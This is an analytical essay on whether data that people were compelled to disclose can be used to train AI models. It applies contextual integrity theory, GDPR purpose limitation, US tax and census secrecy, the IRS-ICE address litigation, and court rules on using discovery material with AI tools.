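| Transmission principle | Compulsion and confidentiality, as before | Sale or licence instead of confidentiality | Conditional disclosure in confidence, with exceptions, as before |

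Training an audit model inside the IRS changes very little, and checking returns is part of collecting tax. The new element is a score that estimates how likely a taxpayer is to have under-reported. Nissenbaum argues that an inference needs its own assessment, even if the organisation obtained the underlying data properly. Here the assessment is fairly easy, since tax officials already form suspicions about returns and choose some to examine. The training therefore passes the first stage, or comes close.

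Whether the IRS should use the scores depends partly on how many honest people the model flags. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar system, in which EU law makes airlines send passenger records to government units that screen them for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The paper cites an estimate that screening with 99.9% accuracy would still wrongly flag 500,000 people a year. An audit model that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 150 million honest returns would produce 150,000 false alarms. Wernick and colleagues couldn't describe the passenger system fully, because Finnish law keeps the software's workings secret. Outsiders might have the same trouble with an audit model, since a tax authority has good reason to hide what triggers an audit.

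The IRS would also have to control what happens to the finished model. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) describes how a developer can take the features a model learned for a harmless task, attach a new classifier and train it on a small second dataset to predict something sensitive. This can work better than training from scratch on the second dataset, and it remains possible after the original data are deleted.

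Selling the same returns to the developer of a commercial language model clearly fails the first stage, because the sender and recipient are new and the returns are sold instead of kept confidential. Removing names would reduce the risk to taxpayers but wouldn't restore the original recipient or terms.

In the second stage, supporters could say that the model would serve the purpose of the tax system by giving people better help with their taxes. That is a reasonable argument for a tax assistant, but people also use a general chatbot to write cover letters and plan holidays. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that developers used to build a system for one application and could choose privacy protections to suit it, whereas a language model serves many settings at once. They recommend building separate systems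 for separate applications. They are writing about what users type into chatbots, but their advice would also help here, because a model that does one job can at least be judged by the purpose of that job. The presumption against the sale stands until someone shows that a general chatbot needs real tax returns to help taxpayers.

The asylum summariser is the hardest case. If the agency trains it in-house, the parameters of the information flow hardly change, and the tool helps with the work for which the applicants gave their interviews. One could compare this to training new medical staff, which Benthall and Cummings include among the purposes of health care. Asylum officers presumably learn from earlier interviews too.

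But an applicant tells her story so that an officer can decide her claim, and she may not expect it to shape how software presents other people's claims. The tool might speed up decisions for people who have waited years, but it might also leave out a detail that would have won someone protection. If applicants came to believe that their words could leak to the government they fled, some would hold things back, making it harder to decide claims correctly. The theory identifies these considerations, but judging which is largest requires evidence about the tool's errors and the applicants' beliefs.

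### Is training a flow at all?

Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information from one party to another. If the IRS trains a model on returns it already holds, and nobody else sees the returns or the model, it is hard to find a flow that could break a norm. Releasing the model does send something to a recipient, but Benthall and Cummings ask who the subject is and what type of information the recipient gets when a model has learned from a million people.

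They propose adding a sixth parameter, the transmission property, which describes what was done to the information technically before it moved. Their main example is differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that no single record can affect the result much. Let *M* be the training procedure, *X* a dataset, and *X*′ the same dataset with one person's record changed. For every set *S* of possible results, the method guarantees that

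Pr[*M*(*X*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*X*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, changing the translator's return can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, which protects her much less. A norm that requires only "differential privacy" is therefore too vague, and Benthall and Cummings want any description of the flow to state both values. The public could accept a model's release outside the agency at one level of protection and reject it at another.

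Contextual integrity judges flows of information, so it doesn't help judge the training of a model that stays inside the agency holding the data. Nissenbaum is "increasingly persuaded" by her collaborator Anupam Datta's suggestion to add a parameter for how data are used, because a company can get data by buying the firm that has them, even where norms would restrict or forbid a transfer between the two. With a use parameter, the theory could distinguish an IRS model that looks for underpaid tax from one that predicts how people vote, even though the tax returns stay inside the IRS in both cases. Without one, an evaluator has to wait until the model produces a score about someone and then judge the score.

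Nissenbaum admits that her theory is hard to apply to what she calls data primitives, such as the electrical pulse from a mouse click, because norms apply only to information that means something to people. A model's weights seem to pose the same problem. The number 0.22 in the one-weight tax model means nothing to the translator, and she is unlikely to have any expectations about where it goes.

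### Norms that were unjust to begin with

Nissenbaum concedes in her book that the first stage is "inherently conservative", since it counts any departure from established practice as a problem. Van de Poel's *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022) says this could be a serious fault when technology changes what people ought to care about. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) adds that a theory based on norms can't reveal violations in established practices. For instance, prisons have recorded inmates' calls for years, so training a model on the recordings may look like a small change to a normal practice, although the inmates had no part in making it normal.

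The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), predicts that the problem would grow if courts adopted the theory. A company that loses a privacy case can change its product slightly and try again. If it wins, the practice spreads until people expect it and it becomes the norm. An agency that trained on asylum files for ten years without a successful challenge could benefit in the same way.

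Nissenbaum grants in reply that some practices may be established only because they suit the powerful. In 2019 she wrote that an evaluator can consider interests, values and purposes directly, without comparing a practice to an older one. She and Engelmann also hold that a norm is legitimate only if it supports the purposes of its setting, so an evaluator can use the theory to condemn an old norm.

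This reply makes the verdict depend entirely on the second stage, which Diamantis also criticises. He objects that its values, which include freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and the pursuit of wealth, are unranked, so two conscientious judges could reach opposite conclusions. He concedes that other theories may all be worse. The objection is stronger for some records than for others. Voters and legislatures have had many chances to revise the norm of tax secrecy, so it makes sense to presume in its favour. Asylum applicants and prisoners had little say in the norms that govern their records, so an evaluator should give those norms less weight.

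### Drawing the setting wide or narrow

Suppose the IRS gives tax returns to an immigration agency to train a model that finds people to deport. Whether the returns have left their original setting depends on whether that setting is tax collection or the state as a whole. Diamantis describes a similar dispute over Google, whose users might see its search engine as a library, while the company sees it as a business with customers and advertisers. He expects each side in a lawsuit to choose the description that helps its case.

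Nissenbaum advises evaluators to start with a familiar setting, such as health care, and then consider smaller settings inside it, such as a teaching hospital. Her census example shows that she doesn't regard the government as a single setting, since both agencies in it belong to the same government. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), a proposal for community-run AI, takes the same view and calls the state a persistent violator because it moves data between settings in the name of security and public order. Settings can also be defined too narrowly. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise researchers who treat each task as its own context, because a context in Nissenbaum's sense is a whole social sphere with roles and values. Summarising asylum interviews, for example, is a task, so the developers of a summariser can't invent norms for it from scratch.

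These rules exclude the most convenient answers, but they still allow a choice between asylum protection and immigration control, both familiar settings with different purposes. A sensible precaution is to run the test at each plausible level and trust the verdict only if it stays the same. The audit model does well whether the setting is tax collection or public finance. The sale to a chatbot developer does badly in both, because the developer belongs to neither. For the asylum summariser, the answer changes if enforcement officers can read the summaries. Their access looks routine if the setting is immigration control, but in asylum protection they are new recipients with a conflicting aim.

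### What research on language models adds

Most recent AI papers that cite contextual integrity examine whether a model follows privacy norms when it handles information, and few examine whether developers should have trained it on that information. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) deliberately moved attention from training data to what models reveal in use. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) surveys later tests, including one built from real court decisions, and reports that larger models and longer reasoning haven't solved the privacy problem for AI agents that work with company documents. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation, found that larger models generally do better on such tasks. The two findings are compatible because larger models can do better and still make mistakes.

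Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine of these studies and concluded that most replace Nissenbaum's idea of privacy with something simpler, such as keeping sensitive data secret or complying with a statute. Even a perfect score would be little help in judging the three cases, because a chatbot could refuse to discuss anyone's income with a stranger even though its developer had bought the tax returns of the entire country.

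Two 2026 papers are more useful for judging training. *Beyond Disclosure* describes "contextual migration", in which an assistant remembers a user's health question and later draws on it when drafting an email to a colleague. The paper notes that the legal idea of a purpose, on which purpose limitation relies, captures only part of what went wrong, because a purpose doesn't correspond neatly to actors, types of information and transmission principles. *Privacy Collapse* found that further training on harmless, high-quality data can unintentionally make a language model worse at respecting the norms of a setting. An agency that trained a summariser on carefully chosen asylum interviews would therefore still need to test whether the tool had become more likely to repeat one applicant's story in the wrong setting.

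## Purpose limitation and secrecy laws

The argument from limited authority depends on each compulsory collection having a specific purpose. That idea has been part of German constitutional law since 1983, when citizens challenged a planned national census with fines for people who refused to answer. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the questions but struck down three of the four rules on sharing the answers.

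### The German census judgment

The court held that people have a right to "informational self-determination": in principle, they decide who gets their personal data and how others use it. Parliament may restrict this right for an overriding public interest, but only through a clear and proportionate law with safeguards against abuse.

In the court's view, even the answer to a trivial-looking question can be harmful, because computers can store it indefinitely and link it to other records. Its sensitivity therefore depends on what officials may do with it. For example, a street address that reveals little in a housing table could help someone find the person who lives there.

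When the state compels people to provide data for administrative work, such as collecting taxes or paying benefits, the legislature must define precisely what officials may use the data for. Officials must need the data for that purpose, and they may not stockpile identifiable records for purposes not yet defined. A plan to keep old tax returns in case they are needed to train a future AI model would seem to fail this test.

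The court set a looser rule for census answers because nobody can list in advance every use for statistics. The state may collect and keep the answers for many purposes, but officials must keep them secret, delete names and addresses as soon as possible, and anonymize the data early. The court also wanted a rule against sending census takers to work close to their own homes.

The act let towns correct their population registers with census answers, and let ministries and municipalities get individual records without names for their own work. The court struck down these rules because the answers could have been used in ordinary administration for purposes the act didn't clearly define. It rejected the register rule despite a ban on using the answers against respondents. But the court let statistical offices give records without names and addresses to researchers who held public posts, since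 researchers are generally not interested in the individual.

The judges' distinction between statistical and administrative work applies fairly well to machine learning, though they weren't thinking about it. Using a model to forecast how many school places a district needs would be statistical work, while using one to pick households for inspection would be administrative. Training the second model on census answers would raise the same objection as the population registers did.

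### Compatible purposes under the GDPR

The GDPR applies purpose limitation to both companies and governments, whether people volunteered their data or were compelled to disclose it. Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with those purposes.

In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) argue that the duty to specify a purpose doesn't restrict much by itself. European regulators have rejected "improving user experience" as too vague, but a video service could probably satisfy them by writing "provide personalized video recommendations." The ban on incompatible uses is stricter. For example, a shop that collects addresses for billing can't use them to recommend products by location.

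Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible. Suppose the translator lives in an EU country, loses most of her work and claims housing benefit. She gives the agency her rent, her bank balance, the names of the people she lives with and a doctor's letter. The agency later wants to train a model on old claims to choose which new claims to investigate for fraud. It would have to consider:

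- The link between the two purposes. This is close, because checking claims is part of paying benefits. It would be weaker if the police wanted the model.
- The context of collection, including the relationship between the person and the organisation. She needed the money and had no other agency to go to. She would expect an official to check her claim, but perhaps not to use it to teach software what a suspicious claim looks like.
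- The nature of the data. The doctor's letter is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.
- The possible consequences for the people concerned. Training doesn't change her payment, but the finished model might delay her next claim or someone else's.
- The safeguards. The agency could replace names with codes, leave out the letter and have a person check every claim that the model flags.

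A narrow model that stays inside the agency would probably pass the Article 6(4) test, especially if the doctor's letter were left out. A model that the agency sold to lenders would do badly on almost every factor. Cases in between are hard to predict because the article doesn't rank the factors. Diamantis found the same problem in the second stage of Nissenbaum's test.

The agency doesn't have to weigh the factors if the reuse is based on the person's consent, or on a law that is necessary and proportionate for certain public aims, such as preventing crime or collecting tax. So a parliament that wants the fraud model can pass a law for it, which the courts can then review. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a system that linked government records to flag possible welfare fraud, breached the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the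 system worked.

### Does training count as research or statistics?

Article 5(1)(b) treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with whatever purpose an organisation originally collected the data for, as long as it applies safeguards. An agency that could call its training "research" or "statistics" would therefore not need to show any link to the reason people gave it their data.

The GDPR's preamble interprets research broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. Biega and Finck point out that this is hard to apply to technology companies. At Google, for example, research scientists work in engineering teams and many of them build products.

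Statistics has a clearer boundary. Under recital 162 in the preamble, the result must be aggregate data, and nobody may use it to support decisions about a particular person. Commercial use doesn't rule out the exemption. In Biega and Finck's example, a company that studies customers who leave is doing statistics when it predicts how many will leave next year, but not when it predicts whether one customer will leave and offers that customer a discount.

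A machine learning developer first trains a model on many people's records and later applies it to one person. The training might count as statistics even though the later use does not. This distinction would help anyone who wants to train on compelled data, because they could argue that training on a million benefit claims is statistical work and that only scoring new claims needs a separate justification.

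The division doesn't work for every model. In some recommendation systems, training produces a list of numbers for each user, which the system then uses to choose that user's recommendations, so the training itself produces a result about an individual. A fraud model that learned a separate profile for every claimant would have the same problem.

Even when the stages are separate, the argument is weak if the developer already plans to use the model on individuals. Recital 162 excludes results that support decisions about particular people, and a fraud model is built to choose whom to investigate. The argument is much stronger for a model that forecasts next year's benefit spending.

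### What agencies must tell people

*Bara* (2015) involved a group of self-employed Romanians who had declared their income to the tax authority. It sent the figures to the national health insurance fund, which then demanded unpaid contributions from them. The two agencies relied on a protocol they had agreed between themselves and never officially published. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law doesn't let agencies transfer and process people's data in this way without informing them.

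In *Bara*, the court applied the 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced. The GDPR still generally requires an organisation to tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose. But an agency that receives data from another one doesn't have to notify each person if a law expressly provides for the transfer and protects their interests. *Bara* therefore protects people well against secret deals between agencies, but poorly against transfers authorised by legislation. It gives people a right to know about a transfer, but no right to refuse it.

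### Recent changes in Britain and proposals in the EU

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection changes took effect in February 2026, adds purposes that automatically count as compatible if the processing is necessary for them. They include detecting crime, collecting tax, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people. A British benefits agency could argue that its fraud model is necessary for detecting crime, and so avoid weighing the five factors. The act also confirms that commercial research can count as scientific research.

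The same act is stricter about data collected on the basis of consent. An organisation that wants to use them for something new generally has to ask again, and it can rely on the list only when it couldn't reasonably be expected to get consent. This rule doesn't protect tax returns, because the tax office never relied on consent to collect them. On this point British law treats compelled data more loosely than data people agreed to give. Many chatbot users won't benefit from the stricter rule either, because companies can often process their messages on other legal grounds.

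The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025, in a package called the digital omnibus. The draft would treat reusing data for research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose, without applying the GDPR's five factors for judging compatibility. It would also define scientific research to include work that serves a commercial interest, and confirm that companies may rely on their "legitimate interests" when they develop AI, unless people's own interests outweigh them. The GDPR doesn't let public authorities rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their official tasks, so this last change would mainly help private developers who train on data they collected or found online. The European Parliament and member governments must agree to the package before it becomes law.

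### Health records under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that took effect in March 2025, is the clearest case of a legislature allowing AI training on records people didn't volunteer. It covers hospital and general-practice records, insurance claims, disease registries and several other kinds of health data. Patients disclosed most of this because they needed care, and doctors had to report some of it by law.

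Anyone, including a company, may apply to a national health data access body for a permit. Article 53 lists the acceptable purposes. Some, such as public health work and official statistics, are reserved for public bodies. But the list also includes health research that trains, tests or evaluates algorithms, including those in AI systems and medical devices, as long as the aim is to benefit patients, health professionals or others who use the results. A company could use the records to build a cancer-detection product and sell it. This is more permissive than the approach Ballantyne and Schaefer propose, which would ban commercialisation when researchers proceed without consent. A project to train a general chatbot would have trouble qualifying, because the research has to relate to health or care.

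Article 54 bans certain uses of the data even with a permit. Nobody may use the data to make decisions that harm a person or group, to set insurance premiums or loan conditions, to decide on job offers, to advertise, or to create harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. Unlike a simple rule of medical confidentiality, these bans still apply after the data leave the doctor's office.

Developers get anonymous records by default, or coded ones if they show that anonymous records wouldn't be enough. They work inside a secure computing environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data. They may therefore take out a trained model only if the model itself doesn't count as personal data.

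Article 71 lets people opt out at any time without giving a reason, and reverse that choice later. But the opt-out applies only to permits that an access body issues afterwards. A company that already has a permit may keep using the person's records under it, and the regulation doesn't require the company to retrain its model. Member states may also pass laws that override the opt-out when a public body, or another body with public-health duties, needs the data for an important public purpose and can't get them another way in time.

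Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and from March 2031 for some kinds of data, including genetic and clinical-trial data. The legislature has therefore announced the new use several years in advance, but the notice comes too late for records created decades ago, for which the opt-out is the only choice patients will get.

### India's separate rules for the state

India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023* distinguishes between data that people provide voluntarily and data processed for state functions. If a person voluntarily gives an organisation data for a specified purpose, the organisation may use the data for that purpose unless she objects. In the act's example, a customer gives a pharmacy her phone number to get a receipt. This allows the pharmacy to send the receipt, but doesn't permit any other use of the number.

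The state has much more freedom to use personal data. It may process the data without consent to perform any function under any law, and it may reuse data from one benefit to decide on another. In the act's example, a pregnant woman enrols in a maternity programme and the government then uses her data to see whether she qualifies for other benefits. That use is probably welcome, but the same kind of provision could support using a model to look for people who shouldn't be getting benefits.

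India's data protection act doesn't apply to personal data that someone has made public under a legal duty. A company that scraped a compulsory public register to train a model could therefore fall outside the act, even though the people in the register never chose to be there. India published detailed rules under the act in November 2025 and gave organisations eighteen months to comply with most of them.

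### Secrecy laws in the United States

The United States has the Privacy Act for federal agencies and stricter secrecy laws for some records, but no general equivalent of the GDPR.

Under the Privacy Act, an agency writes its own list of routine uses, publishes it in the Federal Register and gives the public thirty days to comment. No outside body has to approve the list, but a court can later reject a use on it. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required a "meaningful degree of convergence" between an agency's reason for gathering information and its reason for disclosing it. An agency that gave student-loan files to a chatbot developer would struggle to meet that standard.

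The US Privacy Act restricts agencies' internal use of records less than it restricts disclosure to outsiders. Employees may use a record if they need it for their duties, so an agency can train its own model without declaring a routine use. The act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out most asylum applicants.

Tax returns have had stronger protection since 1976. Until then they were public records, and the executive branch controlled who could see them. Congress changed the law after Watergate and the Nixon White House's attempts to harass people on its "enemies list", as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). Section 6103 of the tax code now makes returns confidential unless Congress has written an exception.

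The IRS has told its staff that Congress didn't want law enforcement officials to get information from the IRS more easily than they could by compelling the taxpayer to hand it over. This principle is close to the test of whether the state could have demanded the same information for the new use alone.

Section 6103 protects what a taxpayer told the IRS more strongly than what the IRS learned from others. In a criminal case unrelated to tax, investigators generally need a judge's order to see a taxpayer's return. A written request from the head of their agency can be enough to get information that came from someone else, such as a client who reported paying the taxpayer.

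IRS staff may use returns to administer the tax system, so the agency can train an audit model on them. An outside chatbot developer has no similar exception. Removing names wouldn't help, because the Supreme Court held in *Church of Scientology of California v. IRS* (1987) that return information remains confidential even without the identifying details. The government may publish totals and averages that nobody can trace to a taxpayer. A trained model is somewhere between a return without a name and a table of averages, and its legal status might depend on whether it has memorised any taxpayer's information.

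Title 13, the census law, has fewer exceptions. The Census Bureau may train a model to produce better statistics, but it can't give people's census responses to a developer. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to let local governments see the bureau's address lists, which they wanted in order to show that the census had missed residents. However, Congress can undo a secrecy law by passing another law. In 1942 it suspended census confidentiality for the war, and in 1943 the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

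### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

The address match between the IRS and ICE has become the main recent test of section 6103. A court can examine a match more easily than it can examine AI training because each disclosure in a match names a person. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, ICE made three requests in 2025.

| Request | People covered | What ICE wanted | Result |
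|---|---|---|---|
| February | About 700,000 | Addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives and internet data | IRS refused |
| Mid-June | Over 7 million | Taxpayer information on its "full alien population" | IRS refused |
| 27 June | About 1.28 million | Last known addresses | IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses on 7 August |

The IRS official in charge of legal review rejected the mid-June request. When the last request arrived, Treasury officials told IRS staff to take it to a different official, who approved it the same day.

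ICE relied on an exception for criminal investigations, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address. The IRS may disclose information only to officers "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, and they may use it only for that investigation. The government told the court that a single ICE employee had received all the addresses. Spending one minute on each of the 1.28 million cases would have taken that employee more than ten years of full-time work.

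The IRS also failed to check the addresses that ICE was supposed to provide. It matched about 90% of the people whose addresses it disclosed (42,695 people) by name and taxpayer number. For them, ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a postal code. The IRS later admitted that some entries were phrases such as "Unknown Address". It estimated that fewer than 5% of the disclosures had this kind of problem, which could still be more than 2,000 people.

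Courts have reached different results because they considered different questions. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block an agreement between the IRS and ICE that four groups had challenged. Edwards (2026), who wrote the opinion, concluded that section 6103 probably allows what the agreement describes. ICE wanted addresses most, and Congress had exempted names and addresses from the stronger protection for information that taxpayers supply. The text also doesn't limit how many addresses an agency may request.

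In September 2026 another panel of the same court considered what the IRS had actually done, and upheld a November 2025 order that stops the agency from sharing more addresses unless it strictly follows the statute. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Judge Cornelia Pillard criticised a procedure that "automates the review of millions of records" without checking each one. When the government complained that the lower court's order hindered law enforcement, Pillard replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". The ruling is preliminary, so the court found only that the challengers are likely to win.

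CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* reports that Pillard also warned officials about the civil and criminal penalties for wilful disclosure. In *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026), the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which had filed a brief on the challengers' side, called the ruling a win for every taxpayer. That description leaves out the February decision, which allows the IRS to send addresses to ICE if the requests are complete and the right officers receive them.

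A separate order from a federal court in Massachusetts bars ICE and its parent department from viewing, copying or relying on the addresses they already have. The government has appealed. According to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, the appeals judges suggested at an October hearing that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns.

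The secrecy law restrained the government only after a lawsuit, and the IRS had already handed over the addresses by the time a court acted. A court can order an agency not to use a list of addresses, but if ICE had trained a model on the list, a judge would also have to decide what to do with the model. Such training would be hard to defend under the exception, because officers may use the information only for the investigation that justified the request, and a model trained on it would still reflect that information when used in later cases.

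### Limits on AI vendors

Agencies also hand over records when they use a company's AI product. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued *Memorandum M-25-22* on how agencies buy AI. It requires contracts to permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial or publicly available models without the agency's explicit consent. The ban covers what officials enter into a product and what it produces. If an official pastes the translator's tax return into an AI assistant, the vendor may not use the return to improve the version sold to other customers unless the agency consents.

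When the translator pastes the same return into a consumer chatbot, the company may train on it if its terms allow it and she hasn't opted out. The procurement rule therefore protects the official's copy of the return better than her own. But the agency can waive that protection without asking her, and a later administration can withdraw the rule without a vote in Congress because it is an executive branch instruction. Where section 6103 or Title 13 applies, the agency's consent isn't enough, because the disclosure must also comply with that law.

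### Stricter about recipients, looser about uses

The law is usually stricter about sharing compelled data with new recipients than about sharing volunteered data. An IRS employee who wilfully leaks the translator's tax return can go to prison for up to five years. If a chatbot company passes on her messages, she generally has to show that it broke its own terms or a general privacy or consumer law, and in much of the United States those laws give her few grounds for a claim.

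The position is often reversed when an organisation wants to put data it already has to a new use. In the EU, if a company trains on the translator's messages because she consented, she can withdraw her consent and ask it to delete them, but she can't make the tax office delete her return while it has a legal duty to keep it. If a statute requires the tax office to run an audit model on every return, she can't object to that either, although she could challenge the statute in court.

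Compelled data are also more exposed to a change in the law. A legislature can change what an agency may do with records it already holds, whereas if a chatbot company rewrites its terms, European regulators may decide that the new terms don't cover old messages. The German court's constitutional rule is the strongest protection against such changes, because an ordinary majority in parliament can't remove it. American taxpayers rely mainly on section 6103, which Congress can amend.

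## Evidence and testimony obtained by court order

Suppose a publisher sues a translator over a late book, and the court orders her to hand over her drafts, emails and bank statements. The publisher is also building a translation model, and her drafts would be good training data. In England or Australia, the publisher generally can't train the model on them, because the court compelled her to disclose them.

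Tax and census secrecy depend on statutes that list who may see a record. In litigation, judges derived a limit on later use from the compulsion itself, so the limit doesn't depend on a statute or an official promise. No other area of law ties later use to compulsion so openly. The limit may not apply when disclosure was voluntary. In *Frigger v Trenfield (No 5)* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia dismissed a contempt application over the later use of some affidavits because the people who lodged them had done so voluntarily.

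### The implied undertaking

The High Court of Australia stated in *Hearne v Street* (2008) that if the law compels one party to a lawsuit to disclose documents or information, the other party may use them only for the purpose for which it received them. This limit covers subpoenaed documents, written answers to questions, witness statements and affidavits. It ends if the court gives permission or receives the material into evidence. Lawyers call use outside the lawsuit "collateral use", and the duty to avoid it the "implied undertaking", or the "Harman undertaking" after an English case.

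Despite its name, the "undertaking" does not require a promise. In *Hearne*, people living near Sydney's Luna Park had sued over noise, and two men connected with the park passed on material from the case while the park was lobbying for a change in the law. Neither man had promised the court anything, but the High Court held that the law imposed the duty on them because they knew the material came from legal proceedings. So a developer that bought the translator's drafts from the publisher, knowing how the publisher got them, would risk punishment for contempt of court, while one that scraped them from a website without knowing their origin probably would not.

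The judges' main reason closely resembles the argument from limited authority. In a 1977 English case that the High Court quoted, Lord Denning called compulsory disclosure an invasion of a private right to keep one's documents to oneself. He concluded that the compulsion "should not be pressed further than the course of justice requires." The rule is also meant to encourage full and frank disclosure, according to *The Harman undertaking*, a guide by the Australian law firm McCullough Robertson. A party who expects her documents to end up elsewhere has a motive to hide some of them.

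Training would almost certainly count as use. Allen & Overy's *Using documents previously disclosed in earlier litigation* describes an English ruling that a company needed permission even to review old documents to see whether they were relevant to a new case. McCullough Robertson say the duty also covers information derived from the documents. They give using documents in a business to gain a competitive advantage as an example of a breach, and the publisher's plan fits that description well. It is less clear whether the finished model would count as "information derived from" the drafts.

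The Supreme Court of New South Wales applied the duty directly to AI in *Practice Note SC Gen 23* (2025), published in the NSW Government Gazette. The note warns that developers may train on what people enter into a generative AI program. It forbids entering material under the Harman undertaking unless the person running the case is satisfied that certain safeguards are in place.

In Australia, the translator can't release the publisher from the duty, even by giving clear and informed consent, because the publisher owes it to the court. In England, *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* let the publisher use a document for something else if the party who disclosed it and the document's owner both agree. Australian courts grant release only in "special circumstances". The Law Society of NSW lists the factors they consider, including whether the document contains personal data and how much it would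 help to achieve justice in a second case. A commercial translation model would contribute little to justice in another case.

### American protective orders on AI

In the United States, litigants can generally do what they like with documents they get in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, unless a judge issues a protective order. In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from publishing details of a religious group's donors and members, which it had obtained only through discovery in the group's lawsuit against it. The newspaper could still publish the same facts if it learned them some other way. Judges can therefore limit later use of material because of how a litigant got it, but someone has to request the order.

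Lawyers are now asking courts to limit the use of compelled evidence with AI. *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (Bush, 2026) describes clauses ranging from a ban on all generative AI platforms to detailed conditions on any AI tool used. The table compares five federal court decisions.

| Case | Material | Rule on AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* (July 2025) | Confidential data | No generative AI platforms |
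| *Jeffries v. Harcros* (25 March 2026) | Everything produced in discovery | Closed tools only |
| *Morgan v. V2X* (30 March 2026) | Confidential information | Only if a contract bars the provider from training on it, limits sharing and allows deletion |
| *Litton v. Roblox* (27 May 2026) | Confidential information | No new clause; the judge's general rules on AI apply |
| *U.S. v. Hoskins* (28 May 2026) | Case materials given to the defence | Notice to the government, and a certificate that the tool won't train on them |

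In *Morgan v. V2X* (2026), a man without a lawyer was suing his former employer for discrimination in a federal court in Colorado. He proposed allowing any "secure, closed-circuit" AI tool whose terms didn't let the provider train on uploads. Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell thought this wording focused mainly on keeping intruders out and didn't adequately address what the provider itself might do. Her clause requires a contract that forbids the provider from storing or using inputs for training. She acknowledged that this rules out most free and cheap tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. She also ordered the man to name any tool he had already used on confidential documents.

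The same order gives some protection to what people volunteer to chatbots. The judge found it reasonable to expect some privacy in those conversations, even though users know that a company stores them. She was deciding whether the employer could see the man's work with AI, not whether the AI company could train on it. The order's rule against training covers only the documents that the employer had to produce.

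In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, people living within three miles of a chemical plant sued its owners in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. The court first restricted AI use with confidential documents. It allowed training on them if the tool served only that lawsuit and the parties destroyed the information afterwards, so it did not object to training itself. In March, it extended the restrictions to every document produced in discovery.

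The residents pointed out that they could legally post the non-confidential documents on a website, and argued that giving them to a public AI tool was no worse. Judge Angel Mitchell answered that such a tool makes information available on a new scale and that nobody can effectively take it back. Her answer isn't fully convincing, because a developer could scrape the website and train on the same documents. She also had fairly little evidence about the tools. The companies had filed no affidavit from a security expert, and she relied partly on the residents' failure to answer the point about deletion.

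She had a better argument about incentives. Companies often have to produce large amounts of irrelevant material along with the few passages that matter. If their opponents could put all of it into a public tool, companies might produce less or redact more. The implied undertaking exists for the same practical reason, which applies whether or not the documents are secret.

In *Litton*, by contrast, Judge Peter Kang refused to add AI restrictions to the court's standard protective order, but he did not rule that anyone may train AI on confidential evidence. The case covers 28 lawsuits over harms allegedly caused by video games, and the defendants had asked for the restrictions. According to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026), Kang refused because his own standing order already covered AI. That standing order requires lawyers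 to obey any applicable protective order and to keep records showing that they did. The article reasonably objects that this refers lawyers back to the document the defendants were trying to improve. EDRM's *Unicorn rejects A.I. protective confidentiality order* (2026) adds that the standing order seems to be mostly about papers filed in court, and that the defendants may ask again later.

Even a well-drafted clause can be hard to comply with. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports a December 2026 decision about Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb had sued over a trademark. Tillman let an AI agent read a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files, and argued that he hadn't uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive. The judge ruled that giving the agent access amounted to submitting the files. The order also required Tillman to certify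 beforehand that he could delete the files from the tool. He said he could erase his own copies but couldn't vouch for the AI provider's retention and backup systems. Most individual users would have the same difficulty.

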